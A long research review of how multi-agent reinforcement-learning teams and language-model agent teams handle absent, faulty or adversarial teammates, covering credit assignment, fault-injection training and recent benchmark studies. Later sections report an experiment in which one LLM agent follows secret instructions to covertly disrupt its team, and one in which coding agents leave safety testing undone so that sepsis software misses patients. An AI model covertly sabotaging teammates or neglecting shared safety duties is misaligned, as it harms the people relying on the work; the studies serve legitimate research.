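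Researchers still end an agent's record when it drops out, for example after a collision. Llanes, Jensen and Coogan (2026), in *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, cut off the forecast of future reward for inactive agents. They also replace an inactive agent's data with zeros, and give the networks each agent's identity and a signal that shows whether it is active. The activity signal would be just as useful for temporary absences, but the cut-off would have to be removed.

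Death masking replaces the critic's input for a dead agent with zeros. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares four ways to handle dead agents in MAPPO and recommends using zeros plus the agent's identity. On a StarCraft map with mixed units, leaving out the identity made the results worse.

For an agent that will return, this input omits how much of the absence is left. In the workshop example, the future is worth 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95 with one block of absence left, but only about 67 with ten. The zeros are the same in both cases, so the critic learns a value in between. Adding the time since the robot left would help if absences tend to have similar lengths.

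A teammate's return causes the opposite error from its departure. Suppose the critic still forecasts 5 when the first robot resumes work. If the second robot keeps covering both stations, the team earns 8 and the advantage is +3, so failing to give the work back looks like a success. Now suppose the critic accounts for the return and has seen the second robot keep covering half of the time and go back to its own station the other half. It forecasts 9, so the advantage is −1 for continuing to cover and +1 for going back.

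A returning agent's memory can also affect how it assigns credit. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), agents could earn a collective reward only if they dropped a key for others to use, and they could not see themselves drop it. When the experimenters told each agent its own last action, simple agents with a memory began to earn the collective reward, though results varied widely between runs. More elaborate multi-agent methods still failed. No agent left during this task, but the result suggests that wiping an agent's memory during a break could make it harder for the agent to learn which of its earlier actions led to a reward.

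### Lower rewards in the wildfire test

In October 2025, Saleh Abadi and Soh examined which assumptions of existing credit methods fail in open teams:

| Assumption | Turnover | Absence |
|---|---|---|
| The set of agents is fixed | Breaks it | Complicates it |
| The set of tasks is fixed | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| The reward function is stable | Breaks it | Complicates it |
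| The future depends only on the current state and actions | No significant effect | Complicates it |
| The same action has the same outcome | Breaks it | Complicates it |

In three rows of the table, absence is a milder problem than turnover, but it affects one assumption that turnover does not. Saleh Abadi and Soh explain that a returning agent has an incomplete history, which interrupts the link between its actions and later rewards. The table is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and much of it depends on how a designer describes the task. If the state includes who is away and how much longer they will be gone, the future again depends only on the current state and actions.

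The experiment trained three simulated firefighters on a 3 × 3 grid with two medium fires, using either DQN, which learns the value of each action, or MAPPO. One version of the task had no changes. In another, agents had to stop to recharge or repair their equipment. Others changed the fires, the agents' abilities, or everything at once. Training lasted 160,000 episodes, followed by 250 evaluation runs.

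Rewards fell significantly when agents were sometimes absent, and the training losses, which measure the networks' errors, became noisier. Learning took about 1.2 times as long to settle across the changing versions. Saleh Abadi and Soh conclude that the changes made the algorithms assign credit wrongly.

All three results would also appear if absences simply made the task harder. A team with fewer working firefighters puts out fewer fires, however well it divides the credit. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which removing one agent made a mapping task take about 50% longer, and removing two made it take nearly three times as long. In a team of three equally fast agents, the loss of labour alone would have almost exactly that effect.

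Noisy losses are just as ambiguous. Suppose a workshop team responds perfectly to absences, which occur unpredictably in 10% of blocks. It earns 5 in blocks with an absence and 10 in the others, so the critic's best possible forecast is 9.5. The average squared error of that forecast is 0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 4.5² = 2.25, compared with 0 without absences. The loss is therefore higher even when the critic's forecast is as accurate as possible. Slower learning is also unsurprising, because the agents have more situations to learn about.

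Saleh Abadi and Soh use MAPPO to represent methods that divide credit between agents, which makes their results harder to interpret. As Zhao and Xie note, MAPPO's advantage estimate does not separate each agent's contribution from the others', even when every agent is present. The evaluation also used a single random seed, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

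### Separating bad credit from a harder task

A better test would measure credit directly. In a simulator that can return to an earlier state, researchers could do the following:

1. Save the state at steps before, during and after an absence.
2. Change one agent's action at that step, and play the episode to its end many times with all policies unchanged.
3. Do the same with the original action, and take the difference in average team reward as the action's real effect.
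4. Compare this effect with the credit that the algorithm assigned.

If credit is the problem, the algorithm's errors should be larger around absences than at other times. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls for benchmarks with similar controlled branching points, repeated continuations and stated uncertainty. Foerster and colleagues point out that StarCraft can't be reset to such a branching point, but many simpler simulations can. Resetting can be easier still with teams of language models. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) covers teams whose written record contains the whole state, so researchers can change one contribution and rerun the task from there to see what follows.

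Measuring errors does not show how much reward they lose the team. For that, researchers could train some teams with ordinary credit and others with credit from replays, each with and without absences. These invented rewards show two possible outcomes:

| | Ordinary credit | Credit from replays |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 100 | 102 |
| With absences, if the task is simply harder | 80 | 82 |
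| With absences, if credit is also at fault | 80 | 95 |

Suppose a team's score drops from 100 to 80 when teammates are sometimes absent, and better credit assignment adds 2 points when nobody leaves. If it also adds 2 points with absences, credit errors don't explain any of the 20-point drop. If it adds 15, absences cause credit errors that account for 13 of the 20 points lost. The replays used to assign credit require a lot of extra simulation, so the ordinary teams should get the same total amount of computing.

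The replays would have to be repeated during training, because an action's effect depends on what the teammates have learned so far. For example, stocking the second station has no value until the other robot has learned to use the items.

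## Does practising absences in training make a team robust?

Practising an absence makes a team better at handling that kind of absence, usually with little loss of normal performance. But practising brief faults helps much less when a teammate is missing throughout. In one set of StarCraft battles, teams without practice won 25% of the time when a unit was missing. Practising random one-step faults raised this only to 33%, while practising being cut off from teammates raised it to 80%.

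A designer can choose the absences for training at random or on a schedule, according to known probabilities, or by searching for those that do the most harm.

### Random crashes and a coach

When Zhao and colleagues taught an agent to press both buttons after its partner froze, they used a "coach", a program that sets the crash rate α during training. At the start of each episode, every agent crashes with probability α and stays crashed until the end. They compared three rules for the coach:

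- **Fixed:** α stays the same throughout training.
- **Rising:** α starts at 0 and grows by the same amount each episode, up to 10%.
- **Adaptive:** after each episode, new α = α + ρ(I − α), where I is 1 if the team's performance reached a set threshold and 0 if it did not.

With ρ = 0.003 and a crash rate α of 10%, a success raises α to 10.27% and a failure lowers it to 9.97%. At that level, α tends to rise if the team succeeds in more than 10% of episodes. It settles where it equals the share of successes.

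The adaptive coach also redraws any episode in which more than nα of the n agents would crash, since many crashes at once may be too hard to learn from. Taken literally, this cap means a team of three practises no crashes until α reaches one third.

The researchers tested the rules in StarCraft, where crashed units acted at random for the whole battle instead of standing still. These are the win rates, averaged over five training runs, when each unit had a 10% chance of crashing:

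| Battle | No practice | Fixed 10% | Rising | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 56.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 79.2 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 43.6 | 48.1 | 48.0 | 51.7 |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 71.6 | 78.0 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 68.6 | 70.0 | 66.6 | 71.3 |

The adaptive coach came first in all four battles, but its lead over a fixed rate of 10% is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues chose its threshold and ρ by searching for the best values. In the first battle, other values gave win rates as low as 65.0%, below the fixed rate's 74.8%.

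These win rates also mix battles with crashes and battles without. With three units and a 10% crash rate, nobody crashes in 73% of battles. The researchers also tested a 1% crash rate, and comparing the two results gives a rough estimate of each kind of battle separately:

| Battle | Nobody crashes: no practice → adaptive | Somebody crashes: no practice → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 68 → 90 | 26 → 51 |
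| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 92 → 94 | 7 → 20 |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 98 → 96 | 52 → 70 |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 92 → 97 | 51 → 52 |

The estimate assumes that the chance of winning after a crash is the same at both crash rates. It predicts the results at a third rate, 5%, to within three points. In three battles, practice clearly helped teams cope with crashes. In the fourth, almost all the gain came from playing better when nobody crashed.

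### Planning with known probabilities

A designer who knows how likely each agent is to leave may be able to calculate a good policy instead of finding one by practice. Fiscko, Kar and Sinopoli (2024), in *Model-Free Learning and Optimal Policy Design in Multi-Agent MDPs*, do this for a team whose central planner sends a signal to each agent. They look for one policy that works well on average across all the teams that might remain. There are 2ᴺ such teams for N agents, which is more than a million for 20 agents.

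Under the following assumptions, the planner does not have to consider them one by one:

- Agent i remains with a known probability βᵢ, independently of the others.
- An agent's next state depends on the team's current state and the agent's own signal, but not on the signals to other agents.
- The team reward is a sum of separate rewards, one per agent, and an agent that has left earns nothing.
- The remaining agents respond to the average of what a missing agent used to do.

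The planner can then keep the original model of the full team and multiply each agent's reward by its probability of remaining:

expected reward = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + β_N r_N.

Suppose robot A can either pack goods or fetch parts for robot B. If A packs, A earns 6 per block and B earns 4. If A fetches, A earns 3 and B earns 9. A remains with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.5:

| Who remains | Probability | A packs | A fetches |
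|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.45 | 10 | 12 |
| Only A | 0.45 | 6 | 3 |
| Only B | 0.05 | 4 | 9 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 7.4 | 7.2 |

The shortcut gives the same averages without listing the four cases. Packing averages 0.9 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.4, and fetching averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.2. The planner should tell A to pack, although fetching would be better if both robots were certain to stay.

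The assumptions ignore B's dependence on A. In the third row, B works alone but still earns 9 under the fetching policy, as if A were still bringing parts. The model also cannot represent one agent taking over for another, because an agent's work never becomes more valuable when a teammate is missing. The workshop with two stations violates the assumptions, since its reward depends on both stations together and is not a sum of two separate rewards.

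The planner can evaluate a new policy before anyone leaves by using recordings of the full team under its current policy. It gives more weight to runs whose actions the new policy would choose more often. For example, if a run contains three actions that are each twice as likely under the new policy, its weight is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

In one simulation, two of four agents left for good after 500 steps. These are the rewards as a percentage of the best possible with everyone present:

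| Policy | Before the departures | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the full team, never changed | 100 | 22 |
| Robust policy | 95 | 37 |
| Best for whichever agents are present | 100 | 42 |

The robust policy scores 5 points lower than the unchanged policy before the departures and 15 points higher afterwards, so it does better overall only if the team spends more than a quarter of its time without those two agents. A planner that can detect the departures and switch policies does better than either. The robust policy's advantage also varied between systems. In 1,000 randomly generated five-agent systems, it beat the unchanged policy on average at only some of the dropout rates.

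### Practising the most damaging faults

Random practice wastes time on faults that hardly matter. If a robot stops for a moment while it has nothing to do, its teammates learn little from it. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, introduce MARTA, which learns where faults do the most damage. At each training step:

1. Every agent chooses an action from its own policy.
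2. A second learner, the Adversary, proposes a faulty action for each agent. In some experiments this action is random, and in others it is the most harmful one the Adversary can find.
3. A third learner, the Switcher, either leaves the team alone or selects one agent to fail.
4. If the Switcher selects an agent, the faulty action replaces that agent's own, while the others act normally.
5. The team receives reward r and learns to increase it. The Adversary learns from −r, and the Switcher from −r minus a cost c for each faulty step.

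Because each fault carries a penalty of c, the Switcher should cause one only if it lowers the team's expected reward by more than c. If c is 2, for example, it should cause a fault that lowers the reward by 3 but not one that lowers it by 1. If c were 0, the Switcher could cause faults constantly, which Mguni and colleagues argue would make the team too cautious. A variant of MARTA replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of faults.

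Mguni and colleagues prove that this contest has a single value v*, the reward the team can secure against the best Switcher and Adversary, and that a form of Q-learning finds it. The proof relies on each update being a contraction, which means it multiplies the gap between any two estimates by at most the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gap of 10 falls to at most 9 after one update and 3.5 after ten.

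The theorem covers learners that store a separate value for every situation and learners that estimate values as a weighted sum of fixed features. It also covers the version with a budget. The researchers acknowledge that it does not extend to deep neural networks, which they use in the experiments.

The main experiments added MARTA to QMIX. In Traffic Junction, agents have to cross intersections without colliding, and in SimpleTag, a group of pursuers has to catch an evader. These are the average rewards over three training runs, with faults during the test:

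| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | 11.1% |
| SimpleTag | 395.3 | 479.8 | 21.4% |
| Level-based foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 44.6% |
| StarCraft, 3 Marines | 1.14 | 2.45 | 114.9% |
| StarCraft, 8 Marines | 4.18 | 4.57 | 9.3% |

The largest percentage gain started from a very low score, rising from 1.14 to 2.45. A perfect game earns 20 on the usual StarCraft scale, so if the researchers kept that scale, the team was still playing badly. The 9.3% gain could be due to chance, because the difference of 0.39 is about as large as the variation between runs of the same method.

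There is better evidence that the timing of faults matters. In Traffic Junction, the Switcher concentrated faults at intersections and at entry and exit points, where one fault can disrupt many other agents. In a separate comparison, the team performed much worse when the researchers replaced the Switcher with random timing.

### Practising without teammates

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disrupt the links between agents instead. Their method, IBAL, divides the team at random into a smaller and a larger group at the start of each training episode, then attacks in two ways:

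- **Observations:** IBAL finds the parts of each agent's observation that reveal most about the other group's actions, and sets them to zero. In practice, the two groups can no longer see each other.
- **Actions:** with a certain probability at each step, IBAL replaces the smaller group's actions with those that have the least connection to what the larger group is doing. In StarCraft, this usually makes the attacked units retreat.

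Both attacks use mutual information to measure how connected the groups are. Li and colleagues' training penalty reduces the same quantity in the agents themselves. The probability of an action attack rises by 10% whenever the team's success rate reaches 80%. Zhao and colleagues' coach similarly makes crashes more common.

Lee and colleagues then tested trained teams with one randomly chosen unit disabled for the whole battle. They compared IBAL with ordinary QMIX and with QMIX trained on other disturbances. One method, Rand-Act, gave one unit a random action in 30% of steps. ROMANCE and WALL used learned attacks that choose harmful actions at critical moments. Averaging the win rates over all six maps gives:

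| Practised in training | Everyone present | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (QMIX) | 97% | 25% |
| Random actions (Rand-Act) | 97% | 33% |
| Varied harmful actions (ROMANCE) | 98% | 40% |
| Harmful actions against one unit, then others (WALL) | 98% | 38% |
| Being cut off from teammates (IBAL) | 99% | 80% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between maps. With eight Marines on each side, disabling one reduced QMIX's win rate from 92.8% to 13.3%, while IBAL still won 87.0% of games. With three on each side, QMIX never won with a unit disabled, and IBAL won 25.0%. Two Marines may be too weak to beat three, which would make some of these losses unavoidable. No method could win with two units disabled on the four maps with the smallest teams, so the researchers reported that test only for the other two maps. On those, IBAL won 71.0% and 58.1% of games, and QMIX won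 35.4% and 1.0%.

IBAL's teams also learned to regroup. When an attack left one Marine vulnerable, a healthier one moved forward to hold the front line. In another battle, the attack drove away the medivac, a flying unit that heals others. Badly injured units followed it, were healed and returned to the fight. Lee and colleagues observed these tactics under IBAL's own attack. The first tactic would also be useful if a unit were disabled, but following a disabled medivac would not help.

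On three of the six maps, IBAL's practice closely resembled the test. The smaller group had at most one unit, and the settings made the action attack certain at every step. In about half of the training battles, one unit was therefore under the attacker's control and out of its teammates' sight for the whole battle. This is very close to a silent, whole-episode absence, so the result on these maps mostly shows that practising long absences prepares a team for them.

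### What practice costs in normal performance

The StarCraft results suggest that practising absences need not reduce normal performance. IBAL matched or beat ordinary QMIX on all six maps when every agent was present. In a newer version of the benchmark, which randomises the units and their starting positions, IBAL raised the win rate of one type of team from 60.9% to 78.1% without any attack. Estimates from Zhao and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, with normal performance changing by −2 to +22 points.

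A team can become less efficient and still have a high win rate, though, because a win that is slow or leaves only one unit alive counts the same as an easy one. Most of the original maps were also too easy to show much improvement, since QMIX already won at least 92.8% of battles on each of those maps.

Some kinds of practice lower performance or slow early learning. Zhao and colleagues found that training with a fixed crash rate of 1% reduced the eight Marines' win rate from 94.1% to 86.9% in tests at the same rate. They suggest that rare crashes act as noise in a task that ordinary training can already handle. In Traffic Junction, MARTA learned more slowly than QMIX at first but ended with a higher reward. Fiscko and colleagues' robust policy lost 5% in the main simulation and at most 10% on average in the randomly generated systems.

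The loss is easiest to explain in Fiscko and colleagues' case, because one robust policy has to serve every possible team. An agent that can detect a missing teammate, like those on the switching team in the workshop, avoids much of this compromise.

### Does practice carry over?

A team cannot practise every possible absence, so the value of practice depends on how well it carries over to absences the team has not practised. The results differ depending on whether the new absence involves a different agent, a different length of disturbance or a different kind of disturbance.

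Practice seems to carry over well when a different agent fails. Mguni and colleagues compared MARTA with EIR, a method for teams with untrustworthy members. The two did about equally well when the same agent always failed. MARTA did better in all four tasks when the test pattern differed from training and any agent could fail at any step. IBAL draws new groups for each episode, so over time every unit has to manage without each of the others.

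A difference in length between practised and real absences is a bigger obstacle. On the map with three Marines, teams that had practised with random one-step actions never won when a unit was disabled, and neither did teams with no practice. This practice gave a small gain on average, but most of it came from a single map. Short faults are poor preparation for long ones. In the workshop, waiting is the best response to a one-block absence, so a robot that has practised only one-block absences will still be waiting in the tenth block of a long absence.

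Practising absences prepared teams for other disturbances better than the reverse. Lee and colleagues also tested teams with random one-step actions and noisy observations. IBAL won 89% of these battles on average, compared with 78% for the teams that had practised the random actions and 80% for those that had practised the noise. This suggests that a team that can fight without a unit for a whole battle can also manage without it for a single step.

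Practice with one kind of disturbance often fails to protect against another, as the study of 82,620 experiments also found. Teams trained with WALL won 85.5% of battles with eight Marines under the attack they had practised, but only 13.5% under IBAL's attack. Teams trained with IBAL still won 79.0% under WALL's attack. When there was no attack but all eight Marines started with 15% less health, IBAL teams won 89.8% of battles, compared with 52.5% for QMIX teams.

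### Does the worst case cover milder ones?

Defenders of worst-case training can reply that a team which survives the most damaging faults should also survive milder ones. In theory this is partly right. Suppose a team plays the best possible policy against MARTA's Switcher, and v* counts the Switcher's costs as well as the team's reward. Leaving out the discount, the team's expected reward under any pattern of faults that the Switcher could have chosen is then at least

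v* − cm,

where m is the expected number of faulty steps. If standing still is one of an agent's possible actions, a temporary absence is one of these patterns, so the guarantee covers it.

But the guarantee gets weaker as the absence gets longer. With c at 0.5, an absence of 20 steps lowers the guaranteed reward by 10. Setting c to 0 would solve this, but would also bring back the constant attacks that MARTA is meant to avoid.

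A guaranteed minimum can also be useless. In the workshop, the worst fault might be a robot that stops working and obstructs its station. Its teammate then earns 0 whether it stays put or comes over, so practising with this fault doesn't teach it to cover both stations. The team is still guaranteed at least 0, but in an ordinary absence it would miss out on 5 per block.

The StarCraft results support a weaker version of the defenders' claim. The harmful attacks in ROMANCE and WALL prepared teams for a disabled unit slightly better than random actions did, but far less well than IBAL did. What an attack takes away seems to matter more than how harmful each action is. IBAL stops agents from seeing a teammate and getting its help, often for much of the battle, as happens when a unit is disabled.

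### Practising the return

None of these experiments combines a long absence with a return. In MARTA's main tests, each step has a 10% or 20% chance of a fault, so a fault lasts at most 1.25 steps on average, even if the same agent fails every time. Training faults can continue from one step to the next, but with the published settings they end after one or two steps on average unless the Switcher selects the same agent again. The crashes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments and the disabled units in Lee and colleagues' experiments last until the end of the episode, and the agents that leave Fiscko and colleagues' simulation never come back.

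Practising complete absences would require only a small change to the training program. Suppose a working teammate has a 0.2% chance of leaving at each step, and an absent one has a 2% chance of returning. The teammate is then away about 9% of the time, in absences that average 50 steps. If the program instead drew a fault independently at each step with a 9% chance, the teammate would miss the same amount of work, but in absences that average about 1.1 steps. A workshop robot would have a reason to take over only during the longer absences, and it would be rewarded for giving the work back only if the episode continued after the teammate returned.

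In training with whole-episode crashes, a crashed teammate never recovers before the episode ends, so an agent with memory may learn to treat every absence as permanent. It would then have no reason to check whether its teammate is back, and might keep doing both jobs after the teammate resumes work.

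## Do teams of language-model agents cope better with a teammate who stops?

Language-model agents usually cope well when a teammate ignores a request, because they can see that the reply is missing and ask again. They do worse when a teammate sends the wrong information or when no agent is responsible for a task. Unlike the teams discussed so far, they don't need to practise with absent teammates, but they depend heavily on messages and on how the work was divided.

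Each agent in such a team is a language model that reads instructions, messages and files, then chooses what to write or do next. Developers usually train the model on its own and form the team afterwards with written instructions. An agent that has never encountered an absent teammate can still reason that a quiet one may be busy, confused or broken, and ask which it is.

### A colleague who does not answer

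The closest test of a silent member comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*. A main agent has to decide which of three candidates, if any, meets a list of conditions, and then calculate a figure such as that candidate's relocation package. Between five and seven colleagues hold the records. The researchers ran 1,000 such tasks with reliable colleagues, then repeated them with one necessary colleague failing in one of three ways:

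- It ignores the first request, but answers if the main agent asks again.
- It answers too vaguely, for example "between 5 and 30 years" of experience instead of 17.
- It answers about the wrong case, for example a background check from April instead of March.

These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the 13 models tested:

| Main agent | All reliable | First request ignored | Vague answer | Wrong case |
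|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 97.4 | 77.0 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 14.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1 | 51.9 | 90.5 | 45.5 |

When a colleague ignored the first request, all of the 13 models except Muse-Glimmer-30B lost at most 3.3 points of accuracy. When the colleague instead answered about the wrong case, accuracy fell by 6 to 79 points, because these replies look like proper answers and many agents never questioned them.

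Work still took longer when a colleague was silent. GPT-5.6 Sol needed an average of 5.0 rounds of interaction instead of 2.2. The model spent about half of the extra rounds waiting, which cannot help when a colleague has overlooked the message. Claude Opus 5 needed only 3.2 rounds. Several silent colleagues at once were harder to handle. GLM-5.3-Flash answered 96.2% of tasks correctly with one silent colleague, but 86.6% and then 70.3% as the number grew.

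This kind of silence is unusually easy to recognise because the main agent has asked a question and expects a reply. In Zhao and colleagues' two-button task, no one was waiting for an answer from the frozen partner. The main agent here also never has to choose between calling a colleague back and taking over, because a second request always works and no other agent has the missing records.

### A written rule for a quiet partner

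In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, language models reason about partners before the game instead of during it. A model has two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game, and no language model takes part in the play. During those two hours, the official feedback comes only from games between copies of the program, though the model can also write other partners and test its program with them. The researchers then pair the finished program with programs from separate runs, which started from differently worded instructions.

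One of the games is OvercookedV2, where a correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. These are the average scores in a kitchen called "grounded coordination ring":

| Method | With a copy of itself | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 164 | −12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with varied partners | 86 | 6 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 158 | 130 |
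| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 152 | 150 |

One of GPT-6 Astra's programs for this kitchen has a rule for a partner who goes quiet. The program can see the recipe and has to get it across to a cook:

1. It stands beside the supply of the ingredient that the soup needs and holds one up as a signal.
2. It counts the steps since it last saw its partner carrying anything. The count matters only if the partner has carried something before.
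3. After 40 steps, it stops signalling and goes to press a button that displays the recipe openly.
4. When it sees the partner carrying something again, it returns to signalling. If the partner became active within 16 steps of an attempt to help, the program waits only 28 steps the next time.
5. It starts no new attempt after step 350.

The rule treats silence as a sign of confusion. It lets a partner who didn't understand the signal read the recipe, but it doesn't help if the partner has left. The program also never reacts if the partner freezes in view while holding an onion, because it counts the partner as active at every step. A program by Claude Opus 5 for another kitchen does take over, cooking alone after a long period of inactivity.

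The scores come from partners who kept working, so they don't show how well either rule handles an absence. Claude Fable 5.1 did run a small test while writing a program for a third kitchen, where the cook can't see which of two soups to make. It paired the cook with a partner that did nothing. With a limit of two deliveries without a signal, the pair scored −3.8, compared with 180 for two working copies. The same limit, which protects against an absent partner, reduced the score with one type of working partner from 165 to 153.

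A designer can read a written rule, find the problem with the frozen partner and correct it without retraining. In a neural network, the same problem would show up only in a test. But 28 or 40 steps may not be a good length of time to wait, whereas a learned policy that has practised absences can adapt its timing to the rewards. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same absence.

### When individual skill does not carry over

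Asking a teammate for help works only if the two agents understand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on small mazes that most could at least partly solve alone. Almost all of the models did worse when each map was split between two copies of the same model, which had to talk and agree on every move. For about two thirds of the models, a single agent given both halves did not do significantly worse than with the whole map, so handling split information was not the main difficulty. In one failed conversation, one copy gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row.

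In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 opened the conversation and a weaker model then replaced it for the rest of the task. A single message from o3 improved the result substantially because it set out a clear notation that the weaker models could follow. When two weak models began and o3 later replaced one of them, o3 helped less the longer the two had already talked. The replaced member never came back, so the experiment tested turnover rather than temporary absence, but it suggests that a departing agent can reduce the damage by leaving clear conventions in the shared record.

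These models date from 2025 or earlier. The programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 show that newer models can produce partners that work together without prior agreement, although the newer models had two hours to prepare, whereas the maze solvers had to sort out misunderstandings as they went.

### A member that works against the team

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested a member that stays busy but does the wrong things. Four agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, had 180 seconds to make soup while talking in a shared chat. In three quarters of the 720 episodes, one of them had secret instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time, from the very start. These results come from the episodes with the milder of two instructions for monitoring teammates:

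| Secret behaviour | Teammates name the member | Actions before anyone mentions a problem | Soups served |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.4 |
| Agrees to one job, then does another | 90% | 47 | 6.0 |
| Takes over teammates' jobs | 88% | 42 | 6.3 |
| Puts half-finished items in inconvenient places | 97% | 77 | 4.7 |

The software helped the agents notice problems by prompting them to speak when it detected a stalled pot or a repeated action, but they had to work out the cause themselves.

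The researchers had fixed the faulty agent's behaviour, so identifying it and asking it to change did not help. Its teammates could only work around it. When it agreed to one job and did another, 48% of the corrections came from agents who said they would change their own plans, often to do the job themselves. When it misplaced items, teammates merely repeated the same request in 64 of 90 episodes. Agents would also be prone to repeat requests to an absent teammate that can't answer.

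The agents had been instructed to cover another role only if it had been idle "for many actions" and was holding up the work, so they did not decide for themselves when to take over.

Making agents more suspicious hurt teams that had no bad member. When a stronger instruction told agents to identify who was causing a breakdown and address that member directly, these teams' output fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Agents blamed teammates for ordinary delays, and each wrongful accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

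In teams with the member that misplaced items, the stronger instruction raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8. But this comparison used only 30 pairs of episodes, and the larger set in the table already averaged 4.7 with the milder instruction, so the true gain may be close to zero. The harm to honest teams is large in both sets.

### Work that belongs to nobody

When a team member stops, nobody is responsible for its job until a teammate takes it over. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to work that nobody is responsible for in teams where every agent is present and cooperative. A manager agent and eight coding agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient,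 but it was impossible to meet both targets. A single agent did the same task for comparison.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, but only 1 and 5 points with the two least capable. Each coder on a team had one module to write, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole system, discover the missed patients or fix the problem.

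The researchers estimated how much each change to the team improved on the ordinary arrangement. They then recalculated the gain after accounting for whether anyone tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (points) | Gain left after accounting for these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
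| One coder named as safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Srinivasan and colleagues call the underlying problem diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a shared duty to the others. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Making one named coder responsible helped more, probably because the duty was clearly assigned to it and it had permission to change any file. The explanation is weaker for a second task, a news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of five models.

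These results suggest that agents may see an absent teammate's work piling up and leave it alone because it lies outside their assignment. Naming a stand-in for each important role in advance could prevent this. But the team would then depend on the stand-in, and the experiment did not test what happens if the safety lead stops.

General rules help less. In *Worse Together* (2026), agents acting for different people placed joint food orders. One of their house rules was not to check out until everyone had something in the order. Putting the rules in the agents' instructions improved the results, but agents that dealt with each other directly still did worse than a single coordinator.

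Another option is to let agents choose their own tasks. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, predict from research on computer networks that one slow agent will hold up a team with fixed assignments. An agent that stops altogether is the extreme case of a slow one. If agents pick tasks as they go, others can work around the slow one, but the agents have to send more messages and are more likely to overwrite each other's files.

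### No real departure and return

None of these studies has a member that works, leaves and then works again:

| Study | What the member does | Kind of problem | Does it leave and return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Ignores the first request | Silent | No, it is silent at first, then answers when asked again |
| *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* | Plays by unfamiliar conventions | Unfamiliar, and silent in one small test | No |
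| Davidson and colleagues | Misunderstands its partner | Incompetent at joint work | No, though some members are replaced for good |
| Heo and colleagues | Breaks its role about 30% of the time | Works against the team | No |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Ignores problems outside its own task | Cooperative, but neglects shared work | No |

A small change to the test by Huang and colleagues would fill part of this gap. One teammate could answer the first question, ignore the next few and then become available again, while a slower teammate held a copy of the same records. The main agent would have to decide how long to keep asking the first teammate, when to switch to the slower one and when to switch back.

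Returning may be easier for a language-model agent than for a robot in one respect, because the agent can read the messages and files its teammates produced while it was away. Like a robot, though, it has to check what has changed before it acts, or it may overwrite its stand-in's work with old versions of the files.
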